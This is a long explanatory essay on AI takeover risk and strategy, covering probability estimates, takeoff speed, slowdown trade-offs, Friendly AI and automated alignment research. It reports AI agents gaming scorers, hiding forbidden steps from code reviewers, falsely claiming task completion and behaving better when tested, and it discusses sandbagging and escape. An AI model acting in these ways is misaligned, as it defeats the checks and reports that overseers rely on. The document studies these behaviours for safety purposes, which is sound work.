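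Success in one layer can even weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They conclude that safety researchers should prepare to turn accidents and near misses into support for a ban, not that people should allow accidents to happen.

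Svarc's published reply, *Defending Alignment*, disputes only how the paper it answers treats the alignment layer. That paper argues that powerful AI systems will have goals that conflict with those of some humans. Svarc points out that the same is true of nation-states, and that nobody concludes from this alone that powerful states will destroy humanity. The usual argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power is also too weak on its own. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it does not follow that he should always seek more. To expect destruction, one has to show that for a wide range of goals, seeking power at humanity's expense would be the system's best choice overall.

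Svarc also thinks their evidence about training is poor. Researchers deliberately constructed many of the cited examples of AI learning the wrong goal, and in one of them the model merely asked an unnecessary question before doing a sum. Half of the failures in another list they cite predate the training method they criticise.

If Svarc is right, a 90% chance of alignment is not unreasonable, and using that figure would cut the moderate optimist's 6% to about 1%. But flaws in the arguments that alignment will fail do not show that it will succeed. Svarc acknowledges that more worrying evidence exists, and the incidents of 2026 have since added to it.

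Joe Carlsmith had already multiplied conditional probabilities in this way in a 2022 report on power-seeking AI. He used six of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, which he soon raised to more than 10%. He gave two steps the lowest probability, 40% each. One was that systems that don't seek power would be much harder to build than systems that do but are still attractive to deploy. The other was that the power-seeking of such systems would grow until nearly everyone was disempowered. None of the steps required an intelligence explosion, so his estimate also includes catastrophes that develop gradually.

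People who disagree about these probabilities seldom disagree about present-day facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about the current technology, but disagreed about how fast new capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures. These two questions are close to the two factors of the product, and evidence can bear on both.

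Combining these sources gives rough values for the product. For the probability of an explosion once AI can do all the research, the low value is 20%, AI Impacts' median for a tenfold speed-up of technology within two years. The high value is 50%, Forethought's rough estimate of the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress. For the second factor, the moderate optimist's 25% and the pessimist's 81% span most of the table. The product then lies between about 5% and 40%. None of these figures is an estimate of exactly the right quantity, and a fast explosion would probably make oversight harder than the table assumes. The range is good evidence that the risk is not negligible, though it gives very little support to any particular number inside it.

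### The probability depends on what people do

All these forecasts include a guess about how hard people will try to prevent the outcome. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, separates this guess from the rest by estimating the risk of an AI takeover at five levels of effort:

- In Greenblatt's Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff.
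- In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for the same purpose.
- In Plan C, the leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then hands the work over to AI systems quickly and perhaps untidily.
- In Plan D, the company as a whole makes little effort, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited compute.
- In Plan E, hardly anyone tries.

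Greenblatt estimates a takeover risk of 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but an estimate averaged over the plans would hide how much the risk depends on the plan. Two people who accept both figures, and so agree about the technology, can still disagree about the overall risk because they disagree about the politics that determine which plan happens. If we consider only these two plans for simplicity, someone who gives Plan A a 90% chance will put the overall risk at about 14%, while someone who gives Plan A a 10% chance will put it at about 68%.

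Someone choosing a strategy needs the probability of disaster under each option, because an overall figure already includes a prediction of what governments and companies will choose. Effort can change either factor of the product. A controlled takeoff makes an explosion less likely, and more time for safety research makes it more likely that the resulting systems are aligned or that people can correct them.

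The difference between 7% and 75% probably overstates how much effort alone can reduce the risk. If rival powers cooperate for ten years, it may be because an early accident made the danger obvious or because their governments already trusted each other, and either would reduce the risk under any plan. Plan A has the lowest risk, but it also requires the most political will. Taking into account how likely each level of effort is, Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

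## How the probabilities decide between strategies

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if an AI system can improve itself quickly by human standards, strategies that rely on people reacting to AI systems and restraining or punishing them will probably fail in the long run. The goals of the first system to greatly improve itself could then determine most of what follows.

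Yudkowsky explains growth rates with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Because a few of these appeared after a delay, the reaction doubled only every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes, or about 14 doublings. With the same multiplication but no delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds, too little time for anyone to react. Fermi was safe because he understood the reaction beforehand and approached the threshold in small steps. Yudkowsky does not claim that AI will behave like uranium, but he notes that it might be worse in one way, because an AI could try to undo the controls placed on it.

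His conclusion rules out waiting for an AI system to misbehave and then stopping it, but leaves open aligning the system beforehand or having an agreement already in force when the explosion begins. It applies only to takeoffs that are too fast for people to react. If generations were three months apart, people would still have some chances to do so.

Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that many disagreements that seem to be about policy come from different expectations about takeoff speed. If AI advances so quickly that a six-month lead brings weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's, the leading country can probably impose its will on the rest. Slowing down is also very attractive if it gives people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrives. Someone who expects AI to speed up science only modestly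 has little reason to care about a six-month lead or about slowing down.

### Preparing for a fast takeoff while trying to avoid one

Writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that the takeoff people should assume depends on the decision they are making, so it is a mistake to plan only for the most likely one.

They thought a slow takeoff would probably go better. Safety researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Many more people would also see the danger, so society might do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. A fast takeoff would bring much less of this help, so each piece of research done in advance would matter more. Technical researchers should therefore generally work as if the takeoff will be fast, even if they think that's unlikely. People choosing a general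 direction for AI should not make that assumption, because their choice may change how likely a fast takeoff is.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of AI modelled closely on the brain, which might be harder to understand and control. That would be bad in a fast takeoff, but an AI that is hard to understand may also be worse at redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people survive a slow takeoff 90% of the time with either brain-like AI or a more transparent design, but survive a fast one 20% of the time with brain-like AI and 40% with the transparent design. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 20% with brain-like AI and 60% with the transparent design, overall survival is 76% with brain-like AI and 60% with the transparent design. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would choose the transparent design, even though it has the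 lower overall chance of survival.

The speed of takeoff also affects who will do the safety work. In a fast takeoff, the danger may never become much more obvious than it is now, so the people who already worry about it will have to do most of the research. In a gradual one, many alignment problems will first appear in commercial products that are too weak to cause a catastrophe, and companies will pay people to fix them. Researchers who expect a gradual takeoff should look for problems that companies are likely to neglect.

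The incidents of 2026 were warnings of this kind, and Anthropic responded with new tests and monitors. But companies have the strongest reason to fix faults their customers can see. If training makes a fault less visible without removing it, a gradual takeoff may bring fewer useful warnings than people expect. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so hiring a hundred times as many people might not make up for starting late.

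To choose between scenarios, a researcher can multiply the probability of each by the difference their work would make in it, which Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls leverage. If a fast takeoff is a quarter as likely as a gradual one but the same work would reduce the risk four times as much, the two deserve equal attention.

Forethought applies this to the date when AI research becomes fully automated, assuming that an earlier date usually means a faster takeoff. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if full automation came in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because an earlier explosion makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk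 in it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers can probably do this, while donors, who need time to spend large sums well, should focus on scenarios closer to 2035. The method is more useful than the numbers, because Forethought admits that it might have reached a different ranking on another day.

### A worked example

The same method can compare whole strategies. Suppose a government can either press on with AI development and alignment research or seek an international slowdown. In a "fast" world, AI research will explode unless people hold it back. In a "gradual" world, takeoff will last for years whatever people do. The table gives the probability that humanity survives, using invented figures.

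| | Fast world | Gradual world |
|---|---|---|
| Press on | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Seek a slowdown and succeed | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seek a slowdown and fail | 0.30 | 0.93 |

If the attempt has a 30% chance of success, seeking a slowdown gives a survival probability of 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.48 in the fast world and 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.93 = 0.936 in the gradual one. Compared with pressing on, this is 0.08 higher in the fast world and 0.014 lower in the gradual one. Because the gain is much larger than the loss, the government should seek a slowdown even if it thinks a gradual takeoff is much more likely, as long as the chance of a fast world is above 0.014 / (0.08 + 0.014), or about 15%.

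This result depends heavily on whether the slowdown is feasible:

| Chance of getting a slowdown | Survival in the fast world if the government seeks one | Seeking one is better if the chance of a fast world is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | never better |
| 20% | 0.42 | 44% |
| 30% | 0.48 | 15% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 5% |

If the chance of success is below about 17%, pressing on is better in both worlds, so the government would not need to know which one it was in. In the fast world, success adds 0.50 to the probability of survival and failure subtracts 0.10, so success has to be at least a fifth as likely as failure for an attempt to be worthwhile. If failure subtracted only 0.05, a 9% chance of success would be enough.

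*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways attempts to pause AI could do harm. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it would help. AI development might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Campaigning for a pause could also intensify competition by drawing attention to the technology's importance. Anyone proposing a slowdown therefore has to estimate both how likely it is to succeed and what will happen if it fails.

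The difficulty of alignment matters just as much. Suppose alignment is easy, so that the chance of survival in the fast world is 0.90 if the government presses on or gets a slowdown, and 0.88 if it seeks a slowdown and fails. Seeking a slowdown then gives a 0.886 chance of survival in the fast world, and pressing on is again better in both worlds.

A government that does not know whether alignment is easy can include this uncertainty in the calculation. If an attempt at a slowdown has a 30% chance of success, seeking one gains 0.08 if the world is fast and alignment is hard, and loses 0.014 in every other case. Seeking a slowdown is therefore better if the chance of a world that is both fast and hard is above about 15%. Someone who gives a fast world a 40% chance, and thinks alignment would be hard in half of such worlds, puts that chance at 20% and should seek a slowdown. Someone who agrees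 about alignment but gives a fast world only a 20% chance puts it at 10% and should press on.

At the break-even point, these worlds would add about nine percentage points to the probability of disaster if the government continued. Current estimates of the probability of an unfriendly explosion range from roughly 5% to 40%, which is too wide to settle the choice even if everyone accepted the invented survival figures.

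### How expectations change what is feasible

The 30% chance of success can change, because countries may be more willing to slow down if they expect others to. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* illustrates this with a race between two countries. One country estimates a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

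To complete the example, suppose that the country values survival in a world it leads at 1, in a world its rival leads at 0.5, and in a world they share at 0.75. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first. The country's expected results are then:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Rushing is better here only if the rival rushes too, which makes this a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where rushing would be better whatever the rival did. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave. With these values, the country should go slowly if it thinks its rival is more than about 46% likely to do the same. Two countries that are each certain the other will rush can therefore end up in a race that neither wanted.

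Carlsmith does not conclude that cooperation is likely. A government that does not believe in the danger may rush ahead regardless of what its rival does, and any agreement has to be verifiable and enforceable. But governments make a race more likely by treating it as inevitable.

### Whether going faster could buy time

OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that developing AI soon could lead to a slower takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs their reasoning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human ability across most tasks, though its two authors do not fully accept it. Only a few companies, all Western, were at the frontier then, so coordination might be easier than it would be later. Less unused computing power had built up, so a breakthrough would cause a smaller jump in capability. A month during takeoff would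 also be more useful than a month before it, because researchers could study the powerful systems themselves.

One reader of that essay estimated that pausing AI development for six months while chips kept improving would lose about three months later, when progress resumed at a faster pace. Another thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time beforehand. If both are right, an early pause gains six months of ordinary research but loses takeoff time worth thirty months of it. The loss would be smaller if the pause also limited chips, and an early pause could still be worthwhile if it were the only one people could arrange.

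A third reader objected that no company can simply choose a slow takeoff, since the speed depends mostly on the technology, but still preferred acceleration after comparing two worlds. In the first, takeoff can be fast and alignment is hard, and the chance of survival is 0% with acceleration and 1% without it. In the second, overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it.

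Nearly all of that difference comes from assuming that restraint is almost useless in the hard world. If restraint raised survival there to 50%, it would be slightly better, at 27.5%. The argument for acceleration therefore needs evidence that overhangs are a major cause of sudden jumps and that extra time would achieve very little if alignment is hard.

### Strategies that help or obstruct each other

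Different people can pursue several strategies at once. Alignment research and a slowdown fit together particularly well, because a slowdown gives researchers more time but is of little use unless somebody does the research. Some advocates of a halt think safety researchers should give up technical work and concentrate on getting a ban. Carlsmith disagrees, because technical work could make a difference whether or not a slowdown happens, and he doubts any slowdown would last for decades. Giving up technical work would make sense only for someone who was very confident that nothing except a long ban could work.

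A combination is also less fragile than a single plan. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's 2025 safety plan to work. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. A second, independent plan with the same chance would raise the probability that at least one works to 68%. The essay recommends that companies prepare different plans for different takeoff speeds. But as with the four layers of safety, a second plan adds much less protection if it shares a weakness with the first, such as relying on AI systems to report honestly.

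Containment can support alignment work by letting a company use AI systems it does not yet trust, but time spent on one during a limited pause can leave less for the other. A leading company could pause when it might no longer be able to control more capable systems, or continue until its systems can take over the safety work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* warns that waiting until that later point to pause probably brings a substantial risk of an AI takeover. For a company in this position, the paper still favours accepting some risk of losing control at the earlier stages, to leave more time to make the handover safe. A company that could count on a ten-year international slowdown would have much less reason to take that risk.

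Seeking a lead can make an agreement less likely. A country with a lead could use the time for safety work, but its rivals cannot be sure that it will. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that American AI development could provoke extreme preventive action if adversaries see it as a severe enough threat, even if AI could never give the United States the advantage they fear. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries. In the worked example, a race for dominance would lower the chance of a slowdown, perhaps below the 17% needed to make seeking one worthwhile.

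The order in which people try strategies matters. A government that already regulates AI companies can tighten its rules if the danger grows. It would have a harder time turning a race for military dominance into an agreement, because by then its rivals would have good reason to distrust it.

Resilience and containment also conflict over whether to release AI systems. Gradual release lets people learn to live with the systems and shows developers how they behave outside the laboratory, but it also gives misaligned systems and malicious users more opportunities to do harm. Releasing a weak system may therefore be useful practice for society, while a system capable of a catastrophe has to stay contained until developers have better evidence about its goals.

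### When waiting is worth its cost

Delaying superintelligence has a downside, because a safe one might cure diseases and reduce other dangers. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it, and would have about 1,400 with it if it let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it then increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the risk that everyone dies. This is true for any risk below about 97%.

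The startling figure comes partly from leaving out future generations and partly from assuming that the only choice is to launch now or never. If waiting is possible, the best time to launch depends on how quickly the risk falls. In Bostrom's models, an early launch is favoured when safety progress is very fast, because the system is soon safe enough, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Long delays make most sense when progress is between these extremes.

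Carlsmith offers a simpler test. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misalignment by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. A year that cut the risk from 20% to 18% would easily pass, but one that cut it from 1% to 0.95% would not. Carlsmith thinks that at least the first few years of a well-run slowdown would pass.

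Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after a system with full AGI capabilities exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He expects it to slow down over the following years. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. This assumes that people can still pause then. In a fast explosion, the system might already be helping to build its successor, and the pause might come too late.

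He also models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its actual risk. If systems don't improve between tests, one with an 80% risk would pass three in a row less than 1% of the time, one with a 20% risk 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. The tests are therefore much better at identifying very dangerous systems than at telling moderately dangerous ones apart. With tests like these, it is better to decide in advance how to respond to each result than to fix a launch date. But some models already behave better when they recognise a test, and a system that did so reliably could pass no matter how dangerous it was.

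A government can also wait before choosing a strategy. In the worked example, where alignment is hard and the chance of a fast world is 30%, seeking a slowdown at once gives a survival probability of about 0.799, and pressing on gives 0.785. If the government could wait until it knew for certain which world it was in, and seek a slowdown only in the fast one, the probability would be 0.809, only about one percentage point higher than if it sought a slowdown at once.

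That small gain disappears if waiting reduces the chance of a slowdown from 30% to below about 25%. This could easily happen in a fast world, where even an ideal observer might need eight or nine doublings of software quality to recognise the acceleration, perhaps too late to act. But the evidence might also persuade other governments. If a clear warning raised the chance of a slowdown to 50%, waiting would give about 0.845, which is much better than acting at once.

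Governments can improve those odds by preparing for a slowdown before they decide whether to impose one, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". While AI development continued, they could work out how to monitor large computing centres and agree on what evidence would trigger a slowdown. If the warning then came in a fast world, they would not have to spend their few remaining months designing inspections.

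## Building an aligned system before or during the explosion

The most direct way to survive an intelligence explosion is to make sure the systems it produces are aligned. Plans for doing this differ mainly in who solves the problem. In the older plan, people work out a solution before anyone builds a powerful AI. In the newer one, which the leading AI companies have adopted, AI systems do much of the research, perhaps while the explosion is under way.

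### The Friendly AI programme

MIRI originally hoped to work out the theory of "Friendly AI" before anyone could build a dangerous AI. This meant solving several problems that had little to do with the AI systems of the time.

One problem was how to make an AI's goals survive self-modification. An AI that rewrites its own code could require a proof that each new version will be safe. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of mathematical logic strong enough to do arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that insists on proving its successor's reasoning sound therefore cannot approve a successor that uses the same logic or a stronger one.

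MIRI also studied how an AI should make decisions when it is unsure of mathematical facts it has not had time to calculate. Another problem was what goal to give the AI. Nobody can write down everything people value, so the usual idea was to specify a procedure for discovering it, such as working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

This plan suits a very fast takeoff, in which people might get only one attempt. But a proof that an AI will keep its goals is useful only if someone can locate those goals in the program. Modern systems get their behaviour from training, and nobody can identify their goals by inspecting the trained system. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed".

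### Whether people are clever enough

In 2011 the computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different objection, that people might not be intelligent enough to carry out the programme. Below some level of intelligence, builders must have almost no chance of making a friendly superintelligence. People seemed to Dai, at best, just barely intelligent enough to make an unfriendly one. It would be a surprising coincidence if both tasks required exactly the same level of intelligence, so people are probably not intelligent enough to make a friendly one.

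Building an aligned superintelligence can hardly be easier than building a misaligned one, because anyone who can do the first could do the second by leaving out the alignment. But Dai does not establish how much more intelligence the aligned one requires. He also treats the intelligence needed as fixed, and research does not usually work that way. An ordinary physicist today can solve problems that Newton could not, because other people have spent three centuries working on them.

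Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI gave a similar reply in 2013. He thought that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out how to build a friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and did not have to finish before others built an unfriendly one, which is easier. If he was right, researchers mainly lack time. If an explosion were ten years away, they would have to work 5 to 15 times as fast as he expected.

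Since 2011, companies have built very capable AI systems without understanding how they work. This supports Dai on one point, since building a dangerous AI seems to take less understanding than the Friendly AI researchers assumed. If alignment does require deep understanding, it is much harder than building a dangerous AI. The difference could be much smaller if trial and error also works for alignment, which most of the newer plans depend on.

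### Raising human intelligence first

Dai's alternative was to make people more intelligent before they built AI. Cloning or embryo selection could produce many more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, and others could try to delay serious AI work until those people had grown up. Drugs, brain surgery and software copies of human brains were other possibilities. Dai thought that if such a project went wrong, the future would at least be more likely to reflect some human values.

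A little extra intelligence could make things worse, however. Dai expected the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI to rise and then fall as the builders became more intelligent. These invented figures show how that could happen:

| Builders | Chance that they build a superintelligence | Chance that it is aligned if they do | Chance of a misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researchers | 40% | 10% | 36% |
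| Moderately enhanced researchers | 90% | 40% | 54% |
| Greatly enhanced researchers | 99% | 90% | 10% |

Muehlhauser's main worry was that a good method of enhancement would spread and speed up science in general, including AI. He leaned, "sadly", towards thinking that the world had a better chance if science moved more slowly. He thought alignment researchers could hardly keep such a method to themselves, unless it came with something like a 10% chance of cancer and only the most committed were willing to use it. He also doubted that a lack of IQ was the real obstacle. People were more likely, in his view, to lack rationality and philosophical skill, which may not keep improving with IQ above about 140.

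Timing is now the most serious objection to enhancing human intelligence. A child born from a selected embryo in 2027 would start a research career around 2050, whereas Anthropic thinks its AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Enhancement would therefore require halting AI development for decades. MIRI's leaders accepted this. Carlsmith reports that by early 2024 they believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability and should enhance human intelligence first. MIRI, the organisation behind the Friendly AI programme, had thus come close to Dai's view of that programme.

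Software copies of human brains might arrive sooner if AI did much of the neuroscience. They would probably have human-like values from the start, and they could run quickly and in large numbers. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith supports careful work on such copies but worries that it would still require too long a slowdown.

### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Without enhanced humans, the obvious source of extra intelligence is AI itself. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. The capability loop is recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can already use safely help make the next ones safe. These current systems might do alignment research, improve estimates of risk, strengthen the world's computer security, or help rival developers agree to hold back.

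The strategy is to use AI to keep safety work ahead of capability research, either by speeding up the former or by restraining the latter. If AI speeds up only capability research while alignment still depends on slow and scarce human labor, Carlsmith expects disaster unless alignment is easy or people hold back development for a long time.

The main milestone is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people could build the superintelligence unaided should also think they could build this AI. This is also a partial answer to Dai, because people would only have to be intelligent enough to build a trustworthy helper.

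People can use an AI helper they do not fully trust if they can check its work and it has no means of taking over. Some critics' objection that people would have to solve alignment before they could trust the helper is therefore not decisive. Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the range of capability in which AI systems can greatly improve safety but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions widen this range.

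The range might not exist. Carlsmith treats capability as a single scale for simplicity, but a real AI can be far ahead in one skill and behind in another. The systems of 2026 are worryingly uneven. Pachocki writes that they are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. Yet in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful research tasks that would take a human four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once.

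An explosion might pass quickly through even a reasonably wide range. If the range covers one year of progress at the recent pace, an explosion that fits three years of progress into one would cross it in four months, and one that fits in ten years of progress would cross it in about five weeks. Completing Muehlhauser's 50 to 150 years of research in four months would mean working 150 to 450 times as fast as unaided humans. His estimate was only a guess, but it shows why supporters of this strategy also want ways to slow AI progress. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop such methods.

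### Research that people can check

More time helps only if people can tell good alignment research from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how easily people can evaluate them. Some just has to improve a number, as much capability research does. Some is like ordinary science, in which experiments and mathematical proofs expose mistakes. The rest is conceptual, and people can evaluate it only by thinking about it, as in philosophy, where they have a much poorer record of reaching agreement.

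Much alignment research is similar to ordinary science, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work, for example by testing whether an AI that gives honest answers to questions people can check also gives honest answers to questions they can't.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, however, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan could fail disastrously even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Somebody eventually has to combine all the research into an estimate of how likely the next AI is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Human judgement on such questions is unreliable, and training an AI to satisfy human judges would leave mainly the mistakes that those judges don't notice. AI systems may also make mistakes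 that nobody thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the purpose of a test to the model taking it.

Sound studies can also lead to a false conclusion if they share an assumption. Imagine ten studies that would each always clear a safe system and would clear a scheming one half the time. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate that the system is scheming, and then sees all ten studies clear it, should lower that estimate to about 0.1% if the studies are independent. But if there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw would make all ten studies clear any system, the estimate should be about 9%. Research by many copies of one model is especially likely to have shared flaws.

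In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an "aether", and their mistake harmed no one. With a powerful AI, people might discover the error only after deploying the system.

### Helpers that might sabotage the work

A scheming helper could hide flaws in its research or deliberately do worse work than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. People would then have to check for deception as well as honest mistakes. Carlsmith sees three ways to still get safe research: scheming may not arise in the systems people want to use, people may detect and prevent it, or they may extract good research even from schemers. He considers the last option "quite scary", since the schemers might also try to escape or manipulate people.

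Tests of four Claude models found no unprompted sabotage of safety research, but AI models are often dishonest about difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. An AI with no hidden goal could therefore still report that it had solved an alignment problem when it had not.

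### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested AI systems on a real alignment problem that a computer can score. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more intelligent than themselves. To study a small-scale version of this, they used a weak language model to teach a stronger one, about eight times its size, to judge which of two chat answers people preferred. The weak model was often wrong. The AI systems being tested had to train the stronger model on these unreliable judgments, with the goal of matching the performance that correct answers would have produced.

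They measured success by how much of the gap in performance a method recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

For example, if the teacher scored 60% and a student trained on correct answers would score 80%, a student that scored 70% would have recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. Each ran its own experiments in its own computing environment and shared its findings on a forum. Within five days they had recovered 0.97 of the gap, with 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. They did much better when each copy started from a different broad research direction, because otherwise they soon settled on a few similar approaches. Detailed human instructions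 on how to do the research worsened their results.

The comparison favours the AI systems, because two people had a week to adapt old methods while the nine agents had 800 hours. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so some of their gain probably came from fitting the test.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the teacher. On a coding task, they ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted the whole set and inferred the correct answer from whether the score rose. Limiting the number of submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict.

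The best method discovered also worked on new problems in mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but not coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the high-scoring methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training infrastructure, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, but so far the methods have succeeded only on small models.

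### From one problem to ten

A larger follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), dealt with failures that matter directly in AI products. It used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Other AI systems inspected the agents' code before each training run, and one of the tests used to judge the results was hidden from the agents.

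The best methods improved behaviour on that hidden test for all ten failures, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one failure from a set of seven. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

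The comparison was not fair, however, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see it more as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose what to measure and AI systems search for methods. That arrangement is also cheaper, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150.

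They also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work. In some cases an agent had hidden a forbidden step, such as using test data, from the system that reviewed its code. The rate is low, but this strategy has to avoid agents that conceal how they got a good safety result.

In an early trial on a large model, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples. The unfinished model's scores for the ten failures came close to those of the finished model. Anthropic did not test whether such gains last through extensive further reinforcement learning, an important gap because that kind of training can itself teach models to please the grader.

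Together, the two studies make it likely that AI can speed up alignment research wherever a good measure already exists, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI can design those measures. Wen and colleagues expect designing measures to become the main bottleneck, and it involves the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

### Anthropic's plan to audit and retrain

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes how a company might align its first human-level AI without a deep theory of alignment. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The company trains a model to be helpful and honest, then audits it in many ways, such as by examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the company looks for the cause, goes back to a point before the problem arose,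 changes the training and tries again. The company keeps monitoring the model after release and retrains it if a serious warning appears.

The plan assumes that ordinary training can align such a system, though not reliably, and that at least one known method would reveal a dangerously misaligned one. In an early example, Anthropic found signs of cheating on coding tasks in partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and reduced the cheating by adjusting the training.

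Trying again carries a risk, because a company that keeps changing a model until it passes the same audits may be selecting for a model that is good at passing them. Anthropic thinks that a company with excellent versions of all the audits Anthropic proposes might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, while a company with only two or three might fail after a handful of attempts. Anthropic also expects both assumptions to weaken once AI becomes much better than people at reasoning, and hopes that automated researchers will have found better methods by then.

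Events since then have been mixed for the plan. Anthropic's checks before release missed how severely misaligned Claude Mythos 5 was, which is the kind of failure the audits should prevent. Monitoring after release then worked roughly as intended. The company found the problem and added new tests, and its next models behaved better in most of them.

### What the leading laboratories say they will do

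The three best-known Western laboratories now expect AI to do much of the alignment research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and to use it on alignment as well as capabilities. But it acknowledged that it has not yet found a safe route to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems.

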